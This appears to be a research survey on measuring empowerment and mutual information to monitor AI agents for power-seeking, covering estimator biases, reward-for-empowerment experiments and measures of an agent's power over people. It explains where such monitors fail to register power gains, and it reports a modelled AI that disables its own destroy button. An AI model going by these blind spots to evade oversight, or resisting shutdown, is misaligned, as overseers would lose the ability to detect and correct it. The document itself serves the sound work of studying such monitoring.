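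The ceiling on InfoNCE estimates can cause errors even when the action carries little information. Suppose the current state narrows the future down to one of 4,096 equally likely groups, and the action narrows it further to one of four parts of that group. The state alone carries 12 bits of information about the future, and the state and action together carry 14, so the action adds 2. With a batch of 256, the best possible InfoNCE values are 7.94 and 7.98 bits, so subtracting them gives less than 0.05 bits instead of 2. EELMA, the method of Song and colleagues, instead subtracts the network's scores, which have no ceiling. But learning what the action adds barely improves the training objective, so training does little to make those scores accurate.

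Estimators without a ceiling tend to be noisy. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proves that the variance of one such estimator, NWJ, is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats and n is the batch size. The same bound holds approximately for MINE in large batches. With a batch of 256, the standard deviation is at least 2.9 bits when the true value is 10 bits, and at least 92 bits when it is 20 bits.

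Estimates become unreliable even if the network has learned the exact ratio between the probabilities of true and shuffled pairs. The estimator has to average that ratio over shuffled pairs, and rare pairs with large ratios dominate the average. In a simple case with 10 bits of mutual information, the ratio is 1,024 for one shuffled pair in 1,024 and zero for the rest. The true average is 1, but a batch of 256 usually contains no such pair and gives an average of 0, while a batch with one gives 4. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits how much extreme ratios can contribute, which greatly reduces the noise but can bias the result.

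"Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators" proposes three checks that any estimator should pass. The estimate should be zero for unrelated quantities, should never increase when the data is processed, and should double for two independent copies of a system. None of the estimators tested on images passed all three. Those that compare true and shuffled pairs failed the doubling test when the information was high, giving almost the same value for two images as for one. The equivalent failure in a monitor would be an estimate that hardly changes when an agent that already controls one server doubles its influence by taking over a second, identical one.

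Ozair and colleagues give one reason for such failures. If a video contains many moving objects, a network can usually recognise the correct next frame among random frames by tracking only a few of the objects. Training then does little to make it learn about the others.

### What newer estimators improve

Recent work has made small amounts of information much easier to measure. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) shows that the size of the observations matters less than the number of hidden variables that link them. In one test, each observation was a list of 500 numbers, but only ten hidden variables linked the two sets of observations. The paper's procedure recovered the true value of 4 bits almost exactly from 256 samples. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 hidden variables, the estimator found only part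 of the information, even with about 100,000 samples.

A monitor may therefore be able to measure an agent's influence over a few important variables even if the agent reads and writes long documents. Slight influence over hundreds of separate variables is much harder to detect, even if it adds up to the same number of bits.

The procedure of Abdelaleem and colleagues also includes a check for unreliable estimates. It repeats the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the results follow a straight line, it extrapolates to unlimited data and gives an error range. Otherwise, it reports failure. A poor network can still pass this check and give a wrong answer. With an added constraint on the network, the method works up to about 10 bits, whereas ordinary SMILE greatly overestimated a true value of 8 bits with plenty of data.

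Other researchers train a single network to estimate mutual information for datasets it has never seen. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) trains its network on 625,000 artificial datasets whose mutual information is known. The network works on small datasets of 10 to 500 samples and gives well-calibrated error ranges, but it has no general guarantee for other kinds of data. *ALICE* (Franzese, Rossi and Michiardi, 2026) reports an average error of 0.13 bits from 1,000 samples on a standard set of 40 tests, less than half that of the best competing method. The examples that Abdelaleem and colleagues list from the same set have only 0.3 to 2.3 bits of mutual information, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be for an agent with 40 bits of empowerment.

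Mutual information remains hard to estimate when its true value is large. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) found no method that was best everywhere. Estimators that compare true and shuffled pairs still gave values far too low when the information was high. MINDE, which uses the same kind of model as many image generators, did better, recovering about 100 of 128 nats when the data followed a bell curve. But it recovered only about 50 when the experimenters rescaled each number to follow a uniform distribution, which leaves the information unchanged.

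MINDE-type estimators also tend to overestimate when data are scarce. One version was wrong by about 4 nats (5.9 bits) on pairs of compressed photographs that shared no information. A detector built on it could flag an agent that has no influence. Most of the other methods failed on raw images but gave nearly exact answers when the photographs were first compressed into short summaries.

### Errors specific to empowerment

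Even a perfect estimator of mutual information can give the wrong value for empowerment. A variational bound misses influence that the policy doesn't use, as Belikov notes, and influence that a weak decoder fails to detect. An agent might have 6 bits of potential empowerment and use 4, of which a weak decoder detects 3. Someone who sees only the 3-bit estimate can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the decoder and how much from influence the agent didn't use.

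An estimate that considers only action sequences fixed in advance can also miss nearly all the influence of an agent that reads before it acts. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) notes that Mohamed and Rezende's method and that of Zhao and colleagues both measure only the influence of fixed sequences. Suppose a screen shows a random six-digit code that opens a door when typed. An agent that reads the screen can decide whether the door opens, which gives it 1 bit of influence over the door. An agent that commits to its keystrokes beforehand has a one in a million chance of opening the door, so its empowerment is about half a millionth of a bit.

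Logs contain no evidence about actions the agent never tries, however many runs they cover. For example, an agent might never open a door that leads to a cupboard in one building and to a control room with 1,000 switches in another, otherwise identical building. Its logs would be the same in both, so no estimator could recover its potential empowerment from them. Rare actions cause a milder version of this problem, since an action that the agent takes on average once in 1,000 visits to a state is missing from 37% of logs that cover 1,000 visits.

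Combining recordings from different agents, as Garg and colleagues do, only partly helps. Their method also uses the same learned model to train its skills and to score them, so the skills may exploit the model's mistakes, which would make the estimate too high.

A longer horizon also makes the estimate harder to obtain because it brings in many more possible futures, but a short horizon misses slow ways of gaining power. Suppose an agent chooses between two equally likely courses of action whose consequences first differ after 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, the randomly chosen future lies that far ahead only about once in 38,000 samples, so the choice scores at most 0.00003 bits. With the longer horizon of γ = 0.99, it can score up to 0.37 bits.

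The choice of what counts as a distinct state can matter even more, as the grid example shows. If the state records the whole route, empowerment over 20 moves is 40 bits from every starting square, so it no longer distinguishes a dead end from a crossroads. If the state records only the agent's square, empowerment differs between the two but doesn't reflect anything the agent changed along the way. For agents that work with text, the encoder that turns descriptions into numbers partly determines which states count as distinct.

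### When comparisons survive the bias

Song and Ermon point out that an estimator that is wrong by a constant factor can still be useful. If every estimate is half the true value, agents with 3 and 6 bits of empowerment score 1.5 and 3. The ranking is correct, and a monitor can halve its threshold to compensate. More generally, comparisons are reliable if the estimate rises with the true value in the same way for every agent and the noise is smaller than the differences between agents. These conditions are most likely to hold when the agents work in the same environment and the monitor uses the same estimator, horizon, state description and amount of data for each.

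A simple threshold can still work when the estimator has a ceiling. If ordinary agents have about 3 bits of empowerment and a suspicious one has 20, an estimator with an 8-bit ceiling still puts the suspicious agent well above the rest. But if the task itself requires 12 bits and an agent acquires 40, both estimates will be 8. Subtracting the baseline then gives an excess of 0 bits instead of 28, and this error grows with the agent's true empowerment.

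A weak model can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent chooses evenly among 16 rooms, and a decoder always identifies its choice, which gives the correct value of 4 bits. Another agent chooses evenly among 64 rooms, but the decoder can only tell which group of eight the room belongs to. The second agent has 6 bits of influence but scores 3. More training data or a better decoder might fix this, but a new threshold wouldn't. MINDE's estimate similarly halved when the data was rescaled, although the information stayed the same.

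*VIScore* (2026) provides evidence from learned world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions. In three simulated tasks, estimated empowerment had correlations of 0.82 to 0.95 with success up to a threshold, which ranged from 59 to 129 nats depending on the task. Above the threshold, the correlations fell to between 0.31 and 0.44. The estimates may have become less accurate, or the extra influence may have stopped being useful; the results don't show which. Either way, differences between high scores predicted success less well than differences between lower ones, so *VIScore* stops counting empowerment above a fixed cap.

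A monitor can adapt Song and Ermon's doubling test to check whether its own estimates have a ceiling. It runs two independent copies of the environment, with an agent in each, and estimates the agents' combined empowerment. If the result is much less than twice the estimate for one copy, the estimator can't reliably measure the empowerment of an agent that gains that much additional control.

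## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents rewarded for empowerment

Most estimation problems disappear in a grid of 25 squares, where a program can closely approximate empowerment and use it as an agent's reward. An agent trained this way is a known positive for testing a detector, because it is rewarded only for influence. If such agents never gathered or guarded options, there would be little reason to look for high empowerment in agents whose motives are unknown. In Thorstad's account of the power-seeking theorems, survival, avoiding shutdown and gathering resources at other agents' expense all count as power-seeking.

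### A key to closed rooms

Ji and colleagues placed an agent at the bottom of a hallway in a five-by-five grid with walls. The agent needed a key from the top of the hallway to enter the closed areas. It could move in four directions or stay where it was, and it could pick up or drop the key only at the top of the hallway. Ji and colleagues estimated the potential empowerment of every state, then trained the agent for 200,000 steps with those estimates as its only reward. The agent walked to the key, picked it up, went to the centre square and stayed there.

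No task required the key, and an agent is better placed with it than without it, so taking it fits Turner and colleagues' definition of a power-seeking action. But taking the key raises empowerment less than it appears to. Before the agent has the key, its potential empowerment already includes the closed areas, because it could fetch the key. Having the key saves only the trip, which takes a handful of steps, while the calculation has an average horizon of 99 steps (γ = 0.99). A monitor with a horizon that long would register little change when the agent picked up the key. If the horizon were shorter than the trip, the closed areas wouldn't count until the agent had the key, and empowerment would then rise sharply.

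### Keeping options and using them

Skill-discovery algorithms, which increase the effective empowerment of a set of skills, produce different behaviour. They usually start every run from the same state, and their objective does not reward the agent for moving to a state where better skills are available. An agent that maximises potential empowerment must find the best set of skills at each state to determine that state's value, and must also find a route to the most valuable states.

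Suppose the agent can also wait in the hub with four doors. A skill-discovery agent with four skills uses each one to enter a different room, which gives it a reward of 2 bits but leaves it with no options. An agent that maximises potential empowerment has five possible next states from the hub (the four rooms and the hub itself), so it receives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for every step it stays there. It never enters a room because doing so would end this reward.

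This agent is rewarded only for having options, yet its effective empowerment is zero because it always waits. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* describes a similar contrast in a simulated world with two food sources. An agent designed to keep its behaviour varied often switched between them, while the policy that maximised empowerment was deterministic. The key-fetching agent also takes the best action every time. A monitor that measured the effective empowerment of single actions would therefore miss the agents that seek empowerment, and might flag the one that only varies its behaviour.

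*Scaling Empowered Agents* combines keeping options open with using them. In each training episode, one policy moves the agent to a promising state, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over. The first policy's reward is the state's estimated empowerment, which is higher when the skills are easier to recognise from their results. The paper describes the first policy as accruing empowerment and the skills as spending it. In a test with a robot gripper and three cubes, the first policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in different directions.

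An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks different things depending on which variables count towards its empowerment. In an arena with a four-legged robot and a ball, the robot went to the middle when all 42 variables counted, including the angles of its own joints. When only the ball's position counted, the robot went to the ball and learned skills for kicking it in different directions. Errors in the empowerment estimate can also change what an agent seeks. An agent trained with Zhao and colleagues' older method sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where empowerment should be low.

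### Gathering, building and surviving

The most demanding test in *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses Crafter, a survival game in which players collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. The agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings, has 17 actions and gets no reward from the game. After a billion training steps, it earned seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run. The best earlier method without outside rewards earned about 5.5 after the same amount of training.

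The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table, and used it to make tools. It dodged or killed zombies and skeletons, and early in training it built a shelter from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

Survival counts as power-seeking by Thorstad's criterion. Gathering resources would count only if other agents lost something as a result, which doesn't seem to have happened here. The agent was rewarded only for influence over its inventory, which partly explains why it collected things. Including health and hunger would have given it a reason to control them, even by lowering its own health. Its survival is more informative, because the agent wasn't directly rewarded for staying alive and had to learn that it can't change its inventory after it dies.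 The shelter is harder to interpret, since placing a plant or a table also changes the inventory.

In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi test whether a bonus for empowerment helps an agent learn to use tools, which give it influence over things it could otherwise barely move. The agent has to get a can into a bin in a 10-by-10 grid and loses a point for every step. It can push the can itself or first fetch a picker, which holds on to the can. The best solution uses the picker and takes 15 steps.

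Some agents received a bonus for empowerment over the full state, and others for "object empowerment", which counts only the can's reachable positions. Over six steps, object empowerment averages 1.4 bits with the picker and 0.6 bits without it. In a second grid, the agent starts with either the picker or a broom, which can push the can but not hold it. Over three steps, object empowerment averages 0.52 bits with the picker, 0.28 with the broom and 0.23 with neither.

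| Situation | Bonus | Average episodes needed to learn the task |
|---|---|---|
| Picker available to fetch | None | 37,438 |
| Picker available to fetch | Full-state empowerment | 31,003 |
| Picker available to fetch | Object empowerment | 28,841 |
| Starts with picker | None | 15,555 |
| Starts with picker | Object empowerment | 11,672 |
| Starts with broom | None | 52,872 |
| Starts with broom | Object empowerment | 37,658 |

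The bonuses cut learning time by 17% to 29%, and in the first grid, agents with a bonus began fetching the picker earlier in training. But agents without a bonus also eventually learned a near-optimal solution. A monitor that examined only the finished agents would see all of them fetch the picker, because the best solution to the task requires it.

Rasheed and colleagues also found that full-state empowerment is a poor guide to which tool is better. Over longer horizons it can be higher with the broom than with the picker, even though the broom gives less control over the can. Because the picker stays with the can while the broom can end up elsewhere, the broom allows more combinations of positions.

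### A head start on unknown goals

If empowered states are good places to start from, an agent that has learned to find them should adapt faster to a new task. Schneider and colleagues tested this by pre-training agents in a gridworld on empowerment alone and then retraining them to reach particular squares. For two simple learning algorithms, REINFORCE and actor-critic, they retrained agents separately for every possible goal, a total of 835 runs per algorithm. Both algorithms learned faster with pre-training than from scratch. DQN also learned faster and achieved better final results, but pre-training made no clear difference to PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method.

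Schneider and colleagues also compared two ways of pre-training. One taught the agent to visit the states within reach equally often, and the other taught it to travel to states with high empowerment. Both helped, but the second helped more. This would be expected from the adaptability bound of Ji and colleagues, although that bound concerns a choice between ready-made skills, not further training.

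A developer might therefore train an agent to seek empowerment only to save time in later training. After being retrained on an ordinary goal, the agent may or may not still prefer positions with many options, and its learning speed can't show whether it does. Such agents would be good test cases for a detector, since their developers would know exactly when and for how long they had been rewarded for empowerment.

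### When several agents want control

Shah and colleagues connected two pendulums at their tips with an elastic tendon. An agent controlled the motor at each pendulum's hinge and chose the action that most increased its empowerment over that pendulum's angle, looking 1.3 seconds ahead. When one motor was much stronger, its agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon kept the weaker pendulum down. When the motors were similarly strong, both pendulums could swing upright together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent.

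The pair with unequal motors comes closest to power-seeking at another agent's expense, but the stronger agent isn't trying to hold the weaker one down. Its calculation treats the weaker agent's actions as noise, and both agents follow the same rule. Whether that rule leads to dominance or cooperation depends on how strong the motors are.

The same rule had a different effect on a simulated flock of 125 agents, which move at constant speed and tend to turn towards their neighbours' heading. When the agents followed only these flocking rules, they soon moved in a single direction, and average empowerment fell as each agent lost control over its own heading. When they also steered to maximise their own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The agents kept their freedom to turn, average empowerment stayed much higher, and no agent dominated the rest.

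Even this pattern depends on what the agents perceive. In an earlier model that Shah and colleagues discuss, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed flocks that stayed together and moved in the same direction. Agents that seek options therefore have no single typical group behaviour.

### Balancing a pole

Pursuing empowerment can be harmless. An agent that controls a pendulum's motor and maximises empowerment learns to balance the pendulum upright, because gravity amplifies every push near the top, so small differences in the motor's commands lead to very different positions. Ignoring friction, a small push moves an upright one-metre pendulum about 11 times as far in one second as the same push could ever move a hanging one.

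Zhao and colleagues trained agents with no reward except estimated empowerment. In the pendulum task, the estimates settled after about 200,000 steps and the policy after about a million. Two earlier estimation methods could keep a ball near the centre of a box but didn't reliably balance the pendulum. Zhao and colleagues' method also kept the Hopper robot standing through test runs of 200 steps, whereas a robot that moved at random fell over.

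They also trained agents to swing up a pole on a moving cart. One agent received a reward for empowerment, another lost points in proportion to the square of the pole's angle from vertical, and a third received a reward only when the pole was close to vertical. All three reached similar final performance. The two agents trained on the angle are a useful negative control. Their potential empowerment rises as they swing the pole up, but only because their task requires a position that happens to give them a lot of influence.

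In another experiment, the agent had both a task and an empowerment bonus. It had to reach a goal through one of two tunnels, and the shorter route went through the narrower tunnel, where the agent had less room to manoeuvre. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal plus β times the empowerment of each state. With a larger β, the agent more strongly preferred the longer route through the wider tunnel. It took longer to reach the goal in exchange for extra influence, although most people would call this caution.

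The outcome depends heavily on β, because the agent stops receiving the bonus when it reaches the goal and the run ends. With γ = 0.95, waiting one more step reduces the goal's value to the agent by 5%, so waiting increases the agent's return if β times the empowerment exceeds 0.05. At the largest value in the experiment, β = 1/800, the empowerment would have to exceed 40. At β = 1/20, an empowerment above 1 would be enough to give the agent a reason never to finish.

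### Reading a sign

Empowerment can also rise because an agent has learned something. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's results, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An agent that wrongly believes a button works has subjective but not objective empowerment over what the button is supposed to control.

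Their example is a small maze with cheese in one side arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters a side arm, it can't leave. At the start, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable choices and its empowerment is 1 bit. After it reads the cue, its three actions have different, predictable results, and its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

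Only the agent's knowledge has changed, not the maze. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs about the results of its actions to the true probabilities, so subjective and objective empowerment are equal throughout. Under those probabilities, the location of the cheese is still random. A monitor that can see the cheese would get a different estimate of empowerment, because it would know the result of each action from the beginning.

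| Moment | Empowerment given what the agent knows (bits) | Empowerment given the cheese's location (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| After reading the cue | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| In a side arm | 0 | 0 |

A monitor can use this difference to tell why empowerment rose. If empowerment rises only when calculated from the agent's knowledge, the agent has learned something. If it also rises when the calculation includes the facts the agent was missing, the agent has moved to a better position or changed its surroundings. The comparison requires access to the agent's beliefs. Wilson and colleagues have this access because they wrote the beliefs into the model.

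The rise in empowerment also depends on what the agent observes. In the standard software version of this maze, the agent also observes its own position, so from the start it can distinguish the results of its three actions and its empowerment is at its maximum. Wilson and colleagues therefore designed a simpler maze. They note that an agent that likes cheese would have no "actual" empowerment, because it would always visit the cue first.

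Belikov describes two other harmless ways to score highly. An agent with a notebook can write random symbols in it, and ten random letters give 47 bits of influence over what the notebook contains. Two agents can also exchange arbitrary messages. If the sender can choose from 1,024 messages and each gets a predictable reply, the sender has 10 bits of influence over the next reply, even if the conversation achieves nothing. Belikov suggests giving agents a limited energy supply, so that they have to stop these activities to recharge. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but limiting energy would make an agent that seeks empowerment look more like one that seeks resources.

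### The same score from different motives

These experiments show that rewarding an agent for empowerment can make it fetch a key, collect tools and keep its options open. The researchers chose the agent's motive in each case, whereas someone using empowerment to detect power-seeking has to infer the motive from the behaviour. The agents trained on the pole's angle end up with the same potential empowerment as the one trained on empowerment, so a high score in an agent trained for something else doesn't show that it tends to seek power.

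Changing the environment could show which of the two motives an agent has. Suppose a latch locks the apparatus as soon as the pole is vertical. An agent that cares only about the angle should still swing the pole up, since the latch will hold it there. An agent that cares about empowerment should learn to avoid triggering the latch, because it has no influence once the apparatus locks. Zhao and colleagues compare how well their agents balance the pole, which doesn't distinguish between these motives.

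How an agent uses its options is another clue. The agent in the maze reads the cue and then enters the arm with the cheese, which reduces its empowerment to zero. The agent with the key stays at the centre of the grid and never settles in any of the rooms it can now enter. Keeping access after finishing a task is therefore more suspicious than gaining it during the task. However, an assistant that keeps its access while waiting for the next instruction would look much the same.

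## Experiments that measure one agent's power over others

An agent that keeps its access after finishing a task may be taking something from other people, but its own empowerment is the same whether or not it is. Suppose a person stands in the hub with four working doors, while an agent elsewhere in the building gets control of a panel with four switches. The agent can set all four switches in one move, which gives 16 possible outcomes. Its empowerment is therefore 4 bits, whether the switches control the lights in an empty basement or lock the four doors.

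| Situation | Agent's empowerment (bits) | Person's empowerment, given what the agent does (bits) | Person's empowerment if the agent turned hostile (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has no panel | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent controls the basement lights | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent controls the locks and leaves the doors open | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent controls the locks and keeps the doors shut | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Worries about power-seeking AI mostly concern the last two rows. Several groups have measured something like the last two columns, usually in small simulated worlds.

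### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two agents that share a maze. POWER is the average value an agent can get over many possible goals. One agent stood for a human and the other for an AI that learns much faster. The human learned first, finding the best policy for each of many random reward functions while the AI moved at random. The experimenters then froze the human's policies and let the AI find its best response to each. The human's POWER was the average reward its frozen policies earned once the AI had adapted.

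The maze has 31 squares, so the two agents can occupy 961 pairs of positions. The agents' goals were statistically unrelated, but the AI's POWER was negatively correlated with the human's across those pairs.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share a square had opposite effects at the two horizons. Short-sighted agents both lose options when they stand next to each other, so they have a shared interest in staying apart. With a long horizon, the AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to block the exit. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

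Harris and simonsdsuo conclude that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete over useful states unless someone aligns their goals. In a smaller grid, the correlation rose to about zero when the agents had the same goal in a fifth of cases and unrelated goals in the rest.

The way Harris and simonsdsuo draw the goals weakens this conclusion. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI takes a step, the human faces a completely new set of rewards. If rewards depended only on an agent's own square, two agents that could pass through each other would have no effect on each other, and the correlation over all 961 pairs would be exactly zero. The figures of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore come from the reward model, not from competition for space. The fall from −0.32 to −0.45 is better evidence because it has a physical cause that would exist under other reward models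 too. Even so, the correlation describes positions and doesn't show how often the AI moves to block the corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

Gladstone AI, the company where they did this work, has released the software as POWERplay. It estimates POWER in small worlds with one or two agents and can reproduce the figures from these experiments.

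### What a teammate could do

POWER requires a distribution of possible goals. When the goal is known, there is a more direct way to measure one agent's hold over another. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of player j over player i as

i's expected reward if everyone acts as usual − i's expected reward if j first makes the single move that hurts i most.

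They train teams to maximise the task reward minus λ times this power, where λ sets how much task reward a player will give up to depend less on the others. In one test, a version of the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks each have a private pot and share a closer one in the middle. The team makes nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot and eight if both use their private pots. But the cook who isn't using the shared pot has to walk past it, and can ruin the other's soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient. In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and a wrong mixture causes an explosion and a penalty of 100,000 points.

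| Kitchen and training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, with power penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, with power penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The penalty reduced each team's task reward by about 10%. It reduced each cook's power over the other by about 60% in the first kitchen and by more than 99.9% in the second.

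The rows without a penalty matter most for detection. The cooks in those rows shared a single reward and had no reason to want power over each other, but they gained it because using the shared pot was quicker. A monitor's report that one mistake could be catastrophic would be correct, but it would not show that either cook had sought that power.

An agent that has already done irreversible harm can also score zero, just as the agent in one of the fork's closed rooms has no empowerment left. This is because the score compares a player's usual move with the worst available move. If every move would make a teammate lose ten points, the player counts as having no power over that teammate. A monitor would therefore have to record the score before the harm happened. It would also need to try out the worst move, which Li and Dennis do with a simulator that they can reset to any state.

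### Assistants rewarded for a person's empowerment

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trains an assistant to increase the control that the person it helps has over their surroundings. The assistant receives its ordinary reward plus a constant times the person's empowerment. It doesn't need to know what the person wants in order to remove obstacles, and it leaves the person to choose where to go.

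Du and colleagues tested an assistant in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person in a corner or in the centre. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the person's goal. The researchers compared it with assistants that try to infer the goal from the person's moves. The step counts leave out failed trials.

| Assistant | Success from corner (average steps) | Success from centre (average steps) |
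|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Increases the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

Goal inference fails when the assistant puts a block on the square the person wants. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no further clues, so both stay stuck. An assistant that increases the person's empowerment avoids this but takes longer, because it opens routes the person doesn't need.

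Du and colleagues also tested the idea on people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land an unstable spacecraft. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and more landings succeeded. Computing empowerment during play would have been too slow, so they instead used the variance of the states that random actions lead to. They acknowledge that this substitute works if noise is small and similar everywhere. The hub where a random door opens would score as high on it as the hub where the doors work.

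Myers, Ellis and colleagues scaled up the approach by using contrastive networks to estimate the person's influence. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the approach to coding assistants, whose suggestions often start well but go on to implement the wrong function. Its method, Empower, trains a language model to increase the programmer's effective empowerment without human feedback. Such help includes writing boilerplate and finishing a line of code, which leaves the larger decisions to the programmer.

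One objection to all of these assistants is that they may value influence the user has no use for. Du and colleagues point out that opening a door adds no empowerment if the door is too small for the person or leads to the same place as another door. But a door to a room that nobody wants to enter counts as much as any other. The board of seven switches described earlier, none of which opens a door, is the extreme case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the problem affects all work of this kind when a person can control more details than they have goals.

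### When helping one person costs another

An assistant that serves one person can harm someone else nearby. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither kind received any reward for the bystander's situation. The paper counts a bystander as disempowered if their total empowerment over a run is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

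| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when assistant increases user's empowerment | Bystander loses when assistant pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each row covers 100 random layouts. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal until the run ended. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-pursuing assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, whereas the empowerment calculation already assumes the bystander moves at random, so freezing them gains little.

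The definition counts a drop of any size. If the reported rates do too, an assistant with no real effect would still appear to harm the bystander in about half of the layouts by chance, so the rates between 43% and 61% are weak evidence on their own. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 96% rate, or for the gap between 27% and 96% for two assistants with the same abilities.

Using a random assistant as the baseline also affects what counts as a loss. In one layout the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves the box that traps them, while a random assistant sometimes does. The bystander therefore has less power than they would with a random assistant, but no less than they would with no assistant. As with the baseline for an agent's own excess power, choosing a baseline here requires deciding what the agent owed to the people around it.

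The program that estimates empowerment also departs from the definition, which uses the agents' actual policies. Under those policies, the simulated bystander plans its route and moves predictably, so its effective empowerment would be close to zero whatever the assistant did. The program instead tries each of the bystander's possible first moves, then has every agent, including the assistant, act at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. This keeps the bystander's predictability from limiting the estimate, but it measures only the situation the assistant has already created. It misses an assistant that would move to block the bystander whichever way the bystander turned.

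In another 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that increases the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell.

### Counting the goals people can reach

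Heitzig and Potham measure how well people can attain their goals, given how the AI actually behaves and how people actually make decisions. This avoids counting control over useless switches and assuming that the assistant acts randomly. An AI that steps into a person's way lowers that person's chances of reaching their goals, even if the map shows an open path.

Heitzig and Potham's measure, individual power, also allows for mistakes, which empowerment doesn't. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With 19 options they pick the right one 53% of the time, and with 100 only 17%. Going from 19 options to 100 raises empowerment from 4.25 bits to 6.64, assuming as usual that the person could choose perfectly. Individual power, with the suggested exponent of 2, falls from 2.40 bits to 1.50. In this example it is highest at 19 options,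 so an AI that maximised it would not add more.

To combine people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I),

where I is each person's individual power, the sum runs over everyone affected, and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one of them drops to 1 bit, P stays below 1 however much the other gains. An average would have hidden the loss of a bystander behind the gains of a user.

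Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, earlier derived algorithms that calculate a measure of this kind from a model of the world or approximate it with reinforcement learning. The measure's quality depends on the quality of that model and its list of possible goals.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of an AI that tries to increase human power over the long term suggests that monitoring only people's losses of power could miss power-seeking. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the AI usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button under most settings, because pressing it would permanently end the AI's help to people. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such an AI could gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.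 People's measured power would rise throughout, although many observers would call an AI that disables its own off switch a clear case of power-seeking.

### Monitoring users from logs

These measures need a simulator or a model of how people behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose one that needs only records of a deployed system, divided into sessions in which a user pursues one of N known goals. It uses two statistics:

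- P̄, the share of sessions in which users get what they were trying to get;
- K̄, the average number of goals that a session satisfies, whether or not anyone wanted them.

K̄/N is the chance that a session satisfies a goal picked at random. The "satisfaction floor" is the divergence between the two rates:

floor = P̄ log₂ [ P̄ / (K̄/N) ] + (1 − P̄) log₂ [ (1 − P̄) / (1 − K̄/N) ].

It is a lower bound on goal revelation, the number of bits that the course of a session reveals about what the user wanted. Unlike the earlier bound, it allows goals to overlap. If there are ten goals and a session satisfies 1.2 of them on average, the chance rate is 12%.

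| Sessions in which users get what they want | Satisfaction floor (bits) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.62 |
| 12% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.18 |

The last row is correct, because even if users never get what they want, their sessions still give some information about their goals by ruling some out. A system that thwarts every user would score about the same as one that satisfies 31% of them, so a monitor has to check that P̄ is above the chance rate before treating the floor as a good sign.

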